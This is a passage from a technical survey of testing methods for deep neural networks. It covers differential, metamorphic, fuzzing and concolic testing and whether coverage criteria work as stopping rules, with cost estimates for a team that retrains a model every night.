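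A third implementation can help locate a fault. In another test, a TensorFlow function accepted a negative setting on the CPU but rejected it on the GPU. PyTorch, which uses the same underlying GPU library, accepted the setting on both. Naziri and colleagues concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow's own code. Comparing the output values was of little help, since the two libraries' CPU results differed by more than a factor of two for the same listed settings. Functions with similar names do not always define their settings in the same way.

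*Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (Ge, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole models instead of single functions. PyTorch can run a model one operation at a time or compile it first for speed, and the results should match within a tolerance. The paper's tool, FlowMuT, repeatedly modifies existing models and checks the results in PyTorch and in MindSpore, another library. It found 79 bugs, while the best of three earlier tools found 28. Ge and colleagues submitted 55 new reports, and developers confirmed 41 of them.

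Twelve of the 14 new PyTorch reports described wrong numerical results without a crash. In one, compiling a function made it return infinity for ordinary finite inputs. A team that tests a model uncompiled but releases the compiled version could miss a fault like this. FlowMuT also has to filter out illegal modifications. Ge and colleagues examined 1,000 candidates by hand and found that 136 were illegal. After the tool's filtering, 3.3 percent of the remaining candidates were illegal.

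Both tools are too slow to test a whole library every night. Naziri and colleagues allowed three minutes for each of 1,034 functions, which comes to about 52 hours. FlowMuT takes about 10.6 seconds per test case, so it could run about 2,700 in the 8-hour window. However, retraining does not change the library, so a team needs these tests only when it upgrades its software. Each night, the team can also run its own 10,000 images through the released version of the model, which adds about 50 seconds if that version is equally fast.

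### Transforming labelled images

Metamorphic testing needs only one model. It transforms existing images and uses a metamorphic relation to check the outputs. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied it to networks that steer a car from camera images. Their tool uses nine transformations:

- It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant.
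- It shifts, scales, shears or rotates the picture, which imitates a different camera position or a moving object.
- It blurs the picture or adds a fog or rain effect.

The metamorphic relation is that the car should steer in much the same way after the change. An exact match would be too strict, since several slightly different angles can be safe. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, an overview by the developers of DeepXplore and DeepTest, give the rule that DeepTest uses:

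(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the steering angle in the human label and θₜ is the angle the network predicts for the transformed image. MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. The constant λ sets the balance between false alarms and missed faults.

Suppose the MSE is 9, which corresponds to a typical error of 3 degrees. With λ = 4, the rule allows errors of up to 6 degrees. If a retrained network has an MSE of 16, the rule allows 8 degrees, so the test becomes more lenient as the network gets worse. A team that compares models from night to night would do better to set a fixed limit in degrees.

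Tian and colleagues report thousands of errors in three leading networks from a self-driving competition held by Udacity, an online-education company. The number depends on λ, and many of the errors may share a cause. The result still shows that simple changes to existing recordings can expose errors without new labels.

The weather effects are the least convincing part of the method. DeepTest lays a picture of rain or fog over the photograph because weather is hard to describe mathematically. The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that such overlays cannot simulate complex weather. Real rain also creates reflections and changes how other cars look. A network may therefore pass the test but fail on a wet road, or fail the test only because the overlay looks unnatural.

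### Strengths and combinations

Each transformation has a strength, such as the angle of a rotation. Very weak transformations reveal little, and very strong ones can change the correct label, so people have to agree on the limits first.

If the team in the running example uses 20 transformations at five strengths, each test image has 100 versions. The 1,000,000 inferences take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, well within one night. The transformations do not depend on the network's weights, so the team can prepare the images in advance. The images would take up about 150 gigabytes if stored in uncompressed colour at 224 by 224 pixels.

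Testing at five strengths still leaves gaps, since a network may pass at rotations of 2 and 4 degrees and fail at 3. VeriVis, another tool in the overview by Pei and colleagues, closes such gaps by relying on the limited number of pixels and pixel values in a digital image, which means that only a finite number of different rotated images exist. The stated upper limit for an image with n pixels is n³ rotations. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 482 million, and checking them all at 5 milliseconds each would take 28 days.

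Combining transformations increases the cost much faster than adding strengths does. The table counts each set of transformations once and ignores their order.

| Transformations applied together | Versions per image | Inferences for 10,000 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 1 million | 83 minutes |
| Two | 4,750 | 47.5 million | 66 hours |
| Three | 142,500 | 1.425 billion | 82 days |

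The 8-hour window allows 576 inferences per image. The original image and its 100 single transformations take up 101 of these, leaving 475, enough to test a tenth of the pairs of transformations. The team could choose these pairs at random or use the greedy search from Tian and colleagues, which favours transformations that have already increased neuron coverage. The combinations found by Tian and colleagues doubled coverage on average compared with manually collected test images. However, the team would have to repeat the search for every new model.

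A million transformed images also provide much less evidence than a million separate photographs. If the network cannot recognise the bus in one photograph, it may fail on all 100 versions of that photograph. Counting the original images with at least one failure better shows how widespread the problem is.

### When training used the same transformations

Developers commonly use augmentation in training, and they may retrain a model on transformed images that it got wrong. Both practices make later tests with the same transformations less independent of training. If training rotated every picture by up to 10 degrees, a test at 5 degrees checks whether the network learned to handle the rotations it was trained on. A pass is useful, but it gives little evidence of how the network handles changes that were not in its training, such as glare or a scratched lens.

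Keeping the test photographs out of training solves only part of the problem, because the network has still been trained on the same type of transformation. Developers can also reserve some transformations for testing and record which ones each training run used. Once they add a reserved transformation to training, they need to replace it with a new one.

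## Generating tests by fuzzing and concolic testing

Before training the new model, a team can list the rotations and brightness changes it will test. It can prepare less of its fuzzing and concolic testing in advance, because each round of tests depends on how the model responded to the previous round.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer have found many serious bugs in ordinary software. They keep a changed input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why this rule works poorly for neural networks. A network performs the same multiplications and additions for a picture of a bus as for a blank image, only with different numbers, so both inputs run nearly the same code.

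Their tool, TensorFuzz, therefore compares activations. It repeats five steps:

1. The input chooser picks an input from a stored collection, the corpus, which at first holds only the seed inputs.
2. The mutator changes the input. For an image, it adds random noise and keeps every pixel within the range of the training data. The user can also limit how far the result may move from the original seed.
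3. The network runs on the changed input, and the tool reads out the activations and any other values the user has asked for.
4. An objective function, which the user writes, checks those values for the fault in question. If it finds the fault, the tool saves the input as a failure.
5. The coverage analyser compares the activations with those it has stored. If they are different enough, the input joins the corpus and can be the starting point for later changes.

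Choosing inputs uniformly at random worked acceptably, but Odena and Goodfellow found it faster to favour recent additions. At time t, the chance of picking input k, which joined the corpus at time tₖ, is

pₖ = e^(tₖ − t) / Σᵢ e^(tᵢ − t)

The tool favours newer inputs because an input that has just produced new behaviour will probably produce more if changed again. It is about 2.7 times as likely to select an input added one time step later than another.

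### Deciding what counts as new

DeepXplore introduced the first coverage criterion for neural networks, neuron coverage, which is the share of hidden units activated by at least one test. A ReLU unit can count as activated when its output is above zero, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* notes that testers may also set a higher threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75. Coverage figures from two tools are therefore comparable only if the tools use the same threshold.

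Odena and Goodfellow considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. They cited an earlier experiment in which 25 randomly chosen test images switched on nearly every unit of a digit classifier. Once every unit has been on, a fuzzer that relies on this criterion keeps no further inputs. The criterion also counts each unit separately, so new combinations of active units don't increase coverage.

TensorFuzz instead treats the activations for one input as a point in space. A new input x joins the corpus if its point lies further than a distance L from the nearest stored point:

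min ‖a(x) − a(xᵢ)‖ > L

Here a(x) is the list of tracked activations, and the minimum covers all stored inputs xᵢ. Suppose the tool tracks three activations, and the nearest stored input produced 1, 0 and 2. A new input that produces 1, 2 and 2 is at a distance of 2, so the tool adds it to the corpus if L is 1.5 but not if L is 3. The tool would add nearly every input if L were very small and almost none if L were very large.

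Finding the exact nearest point becomes slow as the corpus grows, so TensorFuzz uses a faster approximate search. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the final class scores or the layer before them. But they had to find out what was best to track by trial and error, and a team would have to do the same for its own network.

### What TensorFuzz found

In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for inputs that produce NaN ("not a number"), an invalid value that can result from multiplying zero by infinity. They trained a digit classifier for 35,000 steps with a deliberately poor implementation of the loss function, the formula that measures error during training. The classifier reached 98 percent accuracy, and no image in the MNIST dataset triggered a NaN. TensorFuzz triggered one in all 10 runs. A random search without coverage feedback triggered none in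 10 runs of 100,000 samples each.

A gradient search like DeepXplore's would have been hard to use here, because it needs a quantity to maximize, and there is no obvious measure of how close an ordinary number is to an invalid one. The experiment shows that coverage feedback can lead a search to a rare numerical fault, but it can't show how often such faults occur in practice, because Odena and Goodfellow planted this one.

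The second experiment used a digit classifier with no planted fault. Odena and Goodfellow shortened its 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, as developers do to make models smaller and faster. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then searched near individual test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found a disagreement for about 70 percent of the images it fuzzed. Random search found none with the same number of changes.

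This is a strong argument against relying only on a fixed test set when comparing a compressed model with its original. The 70 percent figure is less certain. Odena and Goodfellow do not state how many images they fuzzed, and their plot covers only 10 runs. They chose the limit of 0.4 because nearly all images within it should still have a clear label, but they do not report having people check this. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a black background could become dark grey within this limit.

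The same loop also worked on text. Odena and Goodfellow trained a small language model on Shakespeare and listed ten words it should not produce. The mutator added, deleted or replaced single characters in the opening text. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz made the model produce six of the ten words, while random search made it produce one. Both methods made the model repeat words, so coverage feedback gave no clear advantage for this easily triggered fault.

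### Keeping fuzzed images recognisable

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuzzer that changes images using random noise and seven of the transformations from DeepTest. Four of these eight changes alter pixel values, and the other four move the picture, for example by rotating it.

A fuzzer applies changes on top of earlier changes, so a limit that is safe for one step may not be safe for ten. Several small rotations can add up to a large one. DeepHunter therefore allows only one movement, such as a rotation, for each seed and its descendants. It can alter pixel values repeatedly, but it limits the total change. If less than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, they may change by any amount. Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than a fraction β of the full range.

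For a digit image of 784 pixels, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels may take any value. If more than 15 change, each must stay within 50 of its original brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. After a rotation, the tool measures changes from the rotated image, because almost every pixel would look different compared with the unrotated one.

DeepHunter also handles images in batches, because a GPU can process many at once. It mutates images more if they still have room to change under the pixel rule, and favours batches it has rarely used. If a new batch increases coverage, it goes back into the pool. DeepHunter puts failing images in a separate list and does not change them again.

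Xie and colleagues ran the tool on seven image classifiers with 52 to 94,059 units. They used six coverage criteria and gave each run 24 hours on a computer with a 28-core processor and an NVIDIA V100 GPU. Testing every classifier with every criterion on one such computer would take 42 days.

The runs produced about 256,000 failing images, and the choice of criterion made a large difference. On ResNet-20, a classifier for small photographs, neuron coverage led to no failures, while the other five criteria each led to between 6,100 and 7,900. With neuron coverage, the fuzzer stopped adding to the pool after 24 batches because it could not find any input that switched on a new unit. Every later image was only one change away from one already in the pool, and a single mild change was not enough to fool the network.

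The pixel rule also doesn't replace checking labels. If two people each spent five seconds on every one of the 256,000 failing images, they would need about 710 person-hours. Many of the failures probably share a cause, so a team could sort the images into groups and inspect a few from each.

Xie and colleagues also used fuzzed images to compare versions of a model. They saved the digit classifier LeNet-5 at three points in its training. The two earlier versions scored 98.3 and 98.9 percent on the ordinary test set. The researchers then fuzzed the final version and kept images that it classified correctly. When the fuzzer aimed for activations outside the range seen in training, the earlier versions scored 88.4 and 96.9 percent on the resulting images, which widened the gap between them from 0.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Fuzzed images could help a team see differences between releases that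 are hard to see in ordinary accuracy. However, this method cannot reveal mistakes by the version used to choose the images.

### The concolic loop

Random changes are a poor way to reach a narrow target, such as activating a particular unit for the first time. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepConcolic, a tool that works towards such targets one at a time and can start from a single image.

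The method relies on each ReLU unit being either on or off. For any input, the tool can record which units are on, and this record is called the activation pattern. A network with 1,000 units has up to 2^1000 patterns, or about 10^301, so no test suite can cover them all. Within a single pattern, however, every unit and the network as a whole follow linear formulas.

DeepConcolic first looks for the target that is closest to being met. For each unit that has never been on, it finds the existing test that brings the unit's weighted sum nearest to the point where the unit would switch on. Sums are much larger in some layers than in others, so DeepConcolic scales them before comparing. A sum of −2 in a layer where sums fall to −100 counts as closer to switching on than a sum of −1 in a layer where they fall only to −10.

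The tool then writes a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear conditions. The variables are the pixels and the activations. The conditions require the target unit to be on and every unit in the earlier layers to keep its current state. The program minimises the distance between the new image and the existing one to keep them as similar as possible.

A single ReLU with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 shows how this works. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.5, its sum is −0.6, so it is off. To switch it on, the solver has to satisfy

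2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0

while keeping the larger of the two input changes as small as possible. The best solution raises the first input by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2, giving 0.4 and 0.3. The sum is then exactly zero, which Sun and colleagues count as on.

If the program has no solution, the unit cannot switch on while all the earlier units keep their present states. The target may still be reachable with a different combination of states, but there are too many combinations to check them all.

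When the solver finds an image, the tool checks that it is valid, meaning that it lies within a set distance of an image with a known label. Valid images join the test suite. If there is no valid image, the tool keeps selecting and solving until it exceeds a computation limit, then records the target as failed. The loop ends when every target is either met or failed. DeepConcolic then compares the network's output on each new image with its output on the nearest labelled image and reports any difference as a lack of robustness.

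### Sign-sign coverage

The same loop can also work with stricter criteria, such as sign-sign coverage. This adapts a rule from ordinary software testing, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In a network, a condition is a unit in one layer and a decision is a unit in the next.

For units i and j in neighbouring layers, the test suite needs a pair of inputs for which i and j each change state, from on to off or off to on, while every other unit in i's layer keeps the same state. The test then links the change in i to the change in j. It doesn't strictly prove that i caused the change in j, because the exact activations of the other units in i's layer may still differ between the two inputs.

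Sign-sign coverage has far more targets than neuron coverage. Two layers of 1,000 units each have 2,000 neuron targets but 1,000,000 sign-sign targets, one for each pair of units across the layers. The solver's conditions are also stricter, since two chosen units must change state while the rest of a layer keeps its states.

### What DeepConcolic achieved

Sun and colleagues tested the tool on classifiers for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran it for up to 12 hours on a 24-core computer with 125 gigabytes of memory, and averaged coverage over at least 10 runs.

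On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached 97.6 percent neuron coverage when it limited the largest change to any pixel, and 95.9 percent when it limited the number of changed pixels. DeepXplore reached 80.8 to 82.7 percent, depending on which of its three image changes it used. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 85.0 and 98.6 percent under the same two limits, respectively, while DeepXplore reached 77.6 to 83.3 percent.

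However, DeepXplore finished within seconds. It could also make only its three kinds of change, while DeepConcolic could alter pixels freely within its distance limits. Some of DeepConcolic's extra coverage may therefore come from the wider choice of images rather than the solver. But unlike DeepConcolic, DeepXplore needed two additional networks.

High coverage did not always expose many failures. With neuron coverage and a limit on the largest pixel change, 13.9 percent of the tests for the MNIST classifier exposed a lack of robustness, compared with 0.8 percent for the CIFAR-10 classifier. With sign-sign coverage, the shares were 0.02 percent for MNIST and 0.36 percent for CIFAR-10. Some of the failing inputs differed from the original by only a single brightness level out of 255 or by one pixel.

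Sun and colleagues had to limit the stricter tests. For sign-sign coverage, they started from 1,000 images instead of one and targeted only some of the units. They did not combine this coverage with a limit on the number of changed pixels because the overhead was too high. Counting changed pixels does not fit into a linear program, so this version needed a slower, more general optimisation method.

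DeepConcolic was more clearly useful in a search for sensitive regions. Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of similar images that produce very different activations, scoring each pair by the change in activation divided by the change in the image. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. For this search, it used a step-by-step method instead of a linear program.

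### Concolic testing of transformers

Many newer models are transformers, which use attention to compare each part of an input with the other parts. Attention multiplies activations together and computes exponentials, so fixing the ReLU states no longer makes the whole network linear. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt attention in plain Python so that the concolic tool PyCT could trace it.

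PyCT attaches a formula to each number that depends on the input. When the program compares two such numbers, the tool records which was larger and can later use a solver to find an input that reverses the result. In the paper's small example, an input value v is 2, so 6v + 6 is larger than 12. The tool gives the solver the opposite condition, 12 > 6v + 6, and the solver returns v = −3. With this value, the model's predicted class changes from 9 to 8.

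The solver cannot handle the exponentials, so PyCT replaces each one with its value from the latest run. The resulting formulas are approximate, and a solution to them may not change the real model's answer. PyCT therefore runs the original model on every candidate and reports only the changes it confirms.

Hong and colleagues tested five classifiers on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The tool could change only one of the 3,072 numbers in each image and had 900 seconds per image on a desktop computer. The table compares the tool with differential evolution, a search method that uses only the model's outputs.

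| Model | Parameters | Answers changed by PyCT | Answers changed by differential evolution | Average PyCT time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 | 470 s |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 | 272 s |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 | 327 s |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 85 | 21 | 500 s |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 75 | 33 | 439 s |

PyCT changed 300 of the 500 answers, while differential evolution changed 75. Choosing a good pixel does not explain the gap, because when Hong and colleagues assigned random values to the pixel that PyCT would have changed, they succeeded in only 1 to 5 percent of cases on the two-layer transformer.

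The comparison still makes the concolic method look somewhat better than it is. Differential evolution made little progress near the end of its 900 seconds, possibly because it had used up its allotted queries. Hong and colleagues also did not include a gradient-based attack, which would have had similar access to the model's internals. They counted every changed answer as a success, even when the model had originally misclassified the image, so some changes may have been corrections.

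Much of the paper concerns the order in which the solver tries conditions. PyCT estimates how strongly the units behind each condition influence the prediction, then prioritizes influential conditions that need few earlier steps. On the two-layer transformer, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, this ordering raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. The actual saving is smaller, because these times exclude the time spent calculating the influence estimates, which Hong and colleagues did not record.

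### Progress since 2018

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, which reviews 89 papers published up to April 2025, lists 36 fuzzing tools under a broad definition that also includes DeepXplore and DeepTest. Fifteen use gradients to choose how to change inputs. Others use evolutionary search, or generative networks that produce more natural images. A few tools test models for speech, program code or simple video games.

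The networks under test have grown much less. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST and only 25 used ImageNet. The most common model was LeNet, a family of small digit classifiers, which appeared in 50 papers. Xie and colleagues had already fuzzed ResNet-50, which has 94,059 units, in 2018. A team with a large private model will therefore find many tools but little evidence about how they perform on models that large.

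Published running times are scarce as well. Only two of the test-generation studies in the review measured how long a tool took to reach a coverage target. Eleven reported the average time or number of steps to generate an input, which is more useful for planning but does not show when a run will end.

Concolic testing has had fewer successors. The review describes a later version of the work by Sun and colleagues that replaced the linear-program solver with a gradient search to handle larger networks. The gradient search is faster but, unlike the solver, cannot show that a particular set of conditions has no solution. The review describes translating large networks into formulas as an open problem.

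The paper by Hong and colleagues applies concolic testing to new types of network, including two models with more than 11 million parameters. However, its solver had to find only one input value, while DeepConcolic's linear programs treated every pixel as a variable, so the two sets of results can't be compared as progress on the same problem. The paper leaves full-size vision transformers to future work.

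### The cost for a nightly model

In the running example, a thousand mutations of each test image require 10 million inferences:

10,000 × 1,000 × 0.005 seconds = 50,000 seconds

This is about 14 hours, not counting the time to change the images and compare their activations. The 8-hour window allows 576 mutations per image, or 5,760 if the team fuzzes only the 1,000 images on which the model was least confident. If batching made the GPU eight times as fast, it would finish all 10 million inferences in about 1.7 hours.

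The storage a fuzzer needs depends on what it tracks. Storing 1,000 class scores for each of 100,000 inputs takes 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing all 94,059 activations of a network like ResNet-50 for each input would take nearly 38 gigabytes and make every comparison slower.

Concolic testing depends on the solver. Suppose each call takes 10 seconds and meets exactly one target:

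| Targets | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| All pairs between two layers of 1,000 units | 1,000,000 | 116 days |

These estimates could be too high or too low. One new image often switches on several units, which reduces the number of solver calls, but some targets need many attempts, and the linear programs grow with the network. Solvers can run in parallel on ordinary processor cores. If 24 cores worked 24 times as fast as one, the 10,000 units would take about 1.2 hours, but the million pairs would still take almost five days.

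The run times from Hong and colleagues lead to a similar result. The tool averaged 272 seconds per image on the two-layer transformer, so one computer could process about 106 images in the 8-hour window. All 10,000 would take more than 31 days, even though the tool changes only one number in each image.

This team therefore cannot run sign-sign coverage every night, but it can do a limited fuzzing run. One solver could make 2,880 calls a night, which the team could reserve for units that the fuzzer failed to switch on. The team would have to solve new linear programs after each retraining, because the network's weights are part of the conditions.

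## Deciding when to stop testing

A fuzzer or a concolic tool can always run more tests, so the team in the running example needs a rule for ending the night's tests. An obvious rule is to stop when the tests reach a coverage goal, such as 95 percent of units, but the search may never reach it, and a test suite that does may be no better at exposing faults than one that doesn't.

### Finishing a search and reaching its goal

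A search terminates if it stops after a finite time. It converges if it is certain to reach its coverage goal given enough time. This is separate from whether repeated retraining stabilizes. Any search with a limit on its time or steps terminates, so a finished run is no evidence that the search reached its goal.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a gradient search for a pair of inputs that together meet a coverage target. For each starting image, the search adjusts a second image for a fixed number of steps. If no starting image works, it returns nothing. The search therefore always terminates, but an empty result does not prove that no such pair exists.

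The linear-programming search returns a pair whenever one satisfies the solver's conditions. As with DeepConcolic, however, a "no solution" result rules out only one combination of on and off states.

Random search converges in a weak sense. There are finitely many digital images, so a fuzzer that could produce any of them would almost certainly hit every reachable target eventually. But if only one mutated image in a trillion hits a certain target, a team running 5.76 million inferences a night would wait about 475 years on average. Most fuzzers also keep their images close to the seeds, so they may never produce an image that hits the target.

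A gradient search can also get stuck when a ReLU is off, because small changes to the image usually leave the ReLU's output at zero and the gradient gives the search no direction. Following the gradient of the weighted sum before the ReLU avoids this problem, but the search can still stop at a point where every small change lowers the sum and only a large one would raise it.

### Targets that no input can reach

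Some coverage targets are impossible to reach. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(x − 2) and its input x lies between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is never higher than −1. The unit therefore always outputs zero, however many values of x a fuzzer tries.

Now consider ReLU(x − 0.999999) with the same range of inputs. This unit switches on for about one random value in a million. The chance that a million random tries all miss is

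(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of the time, the fuzzer's record for this unit would be identical to its record for the impossible one. More tries make this less likely but never rule it out.

A solver can distinguish the two units. Given the conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x − 2 > 0 for the first unit, it reports that no solution exists, because x cannot be both at most 1 and greater than 2. For the other unit, it returns a value such as 0.9999995, which the team can run as a test.

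In a deeper network, the contradiction may involve several units. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, a = ReLU(x − 0.5), b = ReLU(0.5 − x), and a third unit computes ReLU(a + b − 0.6). Both a and b can reach 0.5, but a is positive only when x is above 0.5 and b only when x is below 0.5. Their sum therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the third unit never switches on. Bounding a and b separately would allow a sum of 1, so to prove that the unit stays off, a solver has to consider the on and off states of a and b together.

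A coverage goal can be impossible to meet if tests cannot activate every unit in the network. If 30 of a network's 1,000 units can never switch on, coverage cannot exceed 97 percent, and a team that requires 98 percent will keep testing until it runs out of time. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) show a network map in which the tests never activated one unit. They say that either the network does not need the unit, so developers could remove it, or the tests have not exercised it properly, but the map does not show which explanation is right.

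It helps to count undecided targets separately. Suppose a team has 10,000 targets. Its tests hit 9,700, a solver proves 120 unreachable, and the other 180 are undecided. Coverage is 97 percent of all targets and 98.2 percent of those not proved unreachable. These figures apply only to the version of the model that was tested, since retraining can make an unreachable target reachable.

### Why a solver can also run out of time

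Even if solvers can settle these questions, running one on every target may be impractical. In the DeepConcolic paper, Sun and colleagues state that deciding whether any test suite can meet a given coverage requirement is NP-complete. Checking whether an existing suite meets the requirement is much easier, taking time polynomial in the size of the suite.

NP-complete problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. For ReLU networks, the difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns. A network with 30 units has up to 2^30 patterns, or about 1.07 billion. At one millisecond each, checking them all would take about 12 days. With 40 units, it would take about 35 years.

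Practical solvers rule out many combinations at once, and many individual targets are easy. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and even then a solver can eventually find the answer. But nobody can guarantee an answer within eight hours, so solvers also need a time limit. When a solver reaches that limit, the target remains undecided, as it would after a fuzzing run that found nothing.

### How much a percentage depends on the criterion

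Some coverage goals are so easy to reach that meeting them provides almost no information. In one case, 25 random MNIST images activated nearly every unit of a classifier. Usman and colleagues built sets of 800 MNIST images from one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits, and neuron coverage was 100 percent on every set, even the one with a single digit. Sign-sign coverage was 0 percent on every set, so it couldn't distinguish them either.

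They also measured how well standard test sets covered several networks. The table gives the percentage of coverage targets hit for LeNet-5, which classifies digits; ResNet20, which classifies small photographs; and TinyTaxiNet, which tracks the centre line of an airport runway. The section criteria divide the range of each unit's activations during training into equal sections and count how many the tests reach.

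| Criterion | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| 10 sections per unit | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| 1,000 sections per unit | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |

For ResNet20, raising the activation threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduced neuron coverage from 100 to 14 percent on the same tests and network. A goal of 90 percent coverage is therefore meaningless until the team states the criterion and its settings.

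When a standard test set has low coverage, other tests may still reach the missing targets. Sun and colleagues used the linear-programming search to generate tests for ten small digit classifiers and achieved between 86.7 and 100 percent sign-sign coverage. The three lowest figures came from networks with five hidden layers. All ten classifiers had only a few hundred units each, so the result does not show that a team could reach similar coverage on a large model.

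### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage goal is useful as a stopping rule if suites with higher coverage expose more faults. Early experiments found that coverage rose when researchers added adversarial inputs, which an attack has altered to mislead the model. This is weak evidence that coverage tracks faults, because adding any tests tends to raise coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), 5,000 photographs reached 58.5 percent of the activation sections in a ResNet-20 classifier. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8 percent, while adding 5,000 ordinary ones raised it to 64.5 percent.

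In their main study, they therefore compared test sets of equal size, using nine pairs of datasets and models that covered photographs, digits, driving and speech. For each pair, attack method and set size, they built 500 test sets by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This correlation, which compares rankings, is 1 if the sets with more adversarial inputs always have higher coverage, −1 if they always have lower coverage, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

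The results for sets of 1,000 inputs gave little support to coverage goals. For the criterion with 1,000 sections per unit, the correlation was at least moderately positive (0.4 or higher) in only one of 29 combinations of model and attack, and it was negative in 13. Of the five criteria that count units or sections, the best counts units pushed above their highest activation in training. Its correlation was 0.4 or higher in five of the 29 combinations.

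Sign-sign coverage took too much computation to include in the main study, so Chen and colleagues tested it separately on one photograph classifier with one attack. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). With 200 sets, this result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a single model and attack cannot show how sign-sign coverage behaves in general.

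Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better. It scores how unusual an input's activations are relative to the training data's, divides the range of scores into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Its correlation was moderate or stronger for five of the nine pairs, and about 0.91 for the digit classifier. However, the user has to choose an upper limit for the scores. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the digit classifier's correlation under one attack fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and ResNet-20's fell from 0.71 to −0.86. A team could not safely base a release decision on a measure that depends so heavily on one setting.

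The share of adversarial inputs is an imperfect substitute for the number of faults, because the model may fail on many of these inputs for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary inputs alone and found that no coverage criterion had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of wrong answers. This result is weaker than it looks, because an accurate model makes few mistakes on ordinary images. Their digit classifier would get about 13 in 1,000 wrong, which leaves little variation to predict.

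Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count separate faults. They grouped misclassified images by their visual features and by how the model got them wrong, and treated each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two models on 85 percent of a group and tested them on the rest. The models averaged 67 and 69 percent accuracy on those remaining images, compared with 28 and 30 percent on other groups. The groups were imperfect, but the images in each seemed to have something in common.

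They then drew 60 test sets at each of several sizes and measured the correlation between coverage and the number of faults found. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant. With only 60 sets, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or higher to be significant, so the study could have missed weak relationships.

A measure called geometric diversity gave more consistent results. An existing image network turns each test image into a list of features, and the measure calculates the volume that these lists span. Similar images add little volume. On four of the model and dataset pairs, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39, which is still weak on the scale used by Chen and colleagues. The measure does not use the model under test, so its scores remain valid after retraining. But no score indicates that testing is complete,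 so the measure is better suited to choosing between test sets than to deciding when to stop.

Measuring coverage also takes time. On a 32-core workstation, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 22.6 minutes to collect neuron coverage for 1,000 inputs to ResNet-50. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 3.8 hours, almost half the night in the running example, although a GPU might be much faster.

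### A measure with no maximum

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) to avoid the arbitrary thresholds of earlier criteria. For each layer, NLC averages the absolute values in the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations vary and how they vary together. It then adds up the averages for all layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage criterion.

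Their first objection is that adding tests can lower the score, whereas under a proper coverage criterion, adding a test never reduces coverage. Suppose two tests give one unit activations of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes the first two tests.

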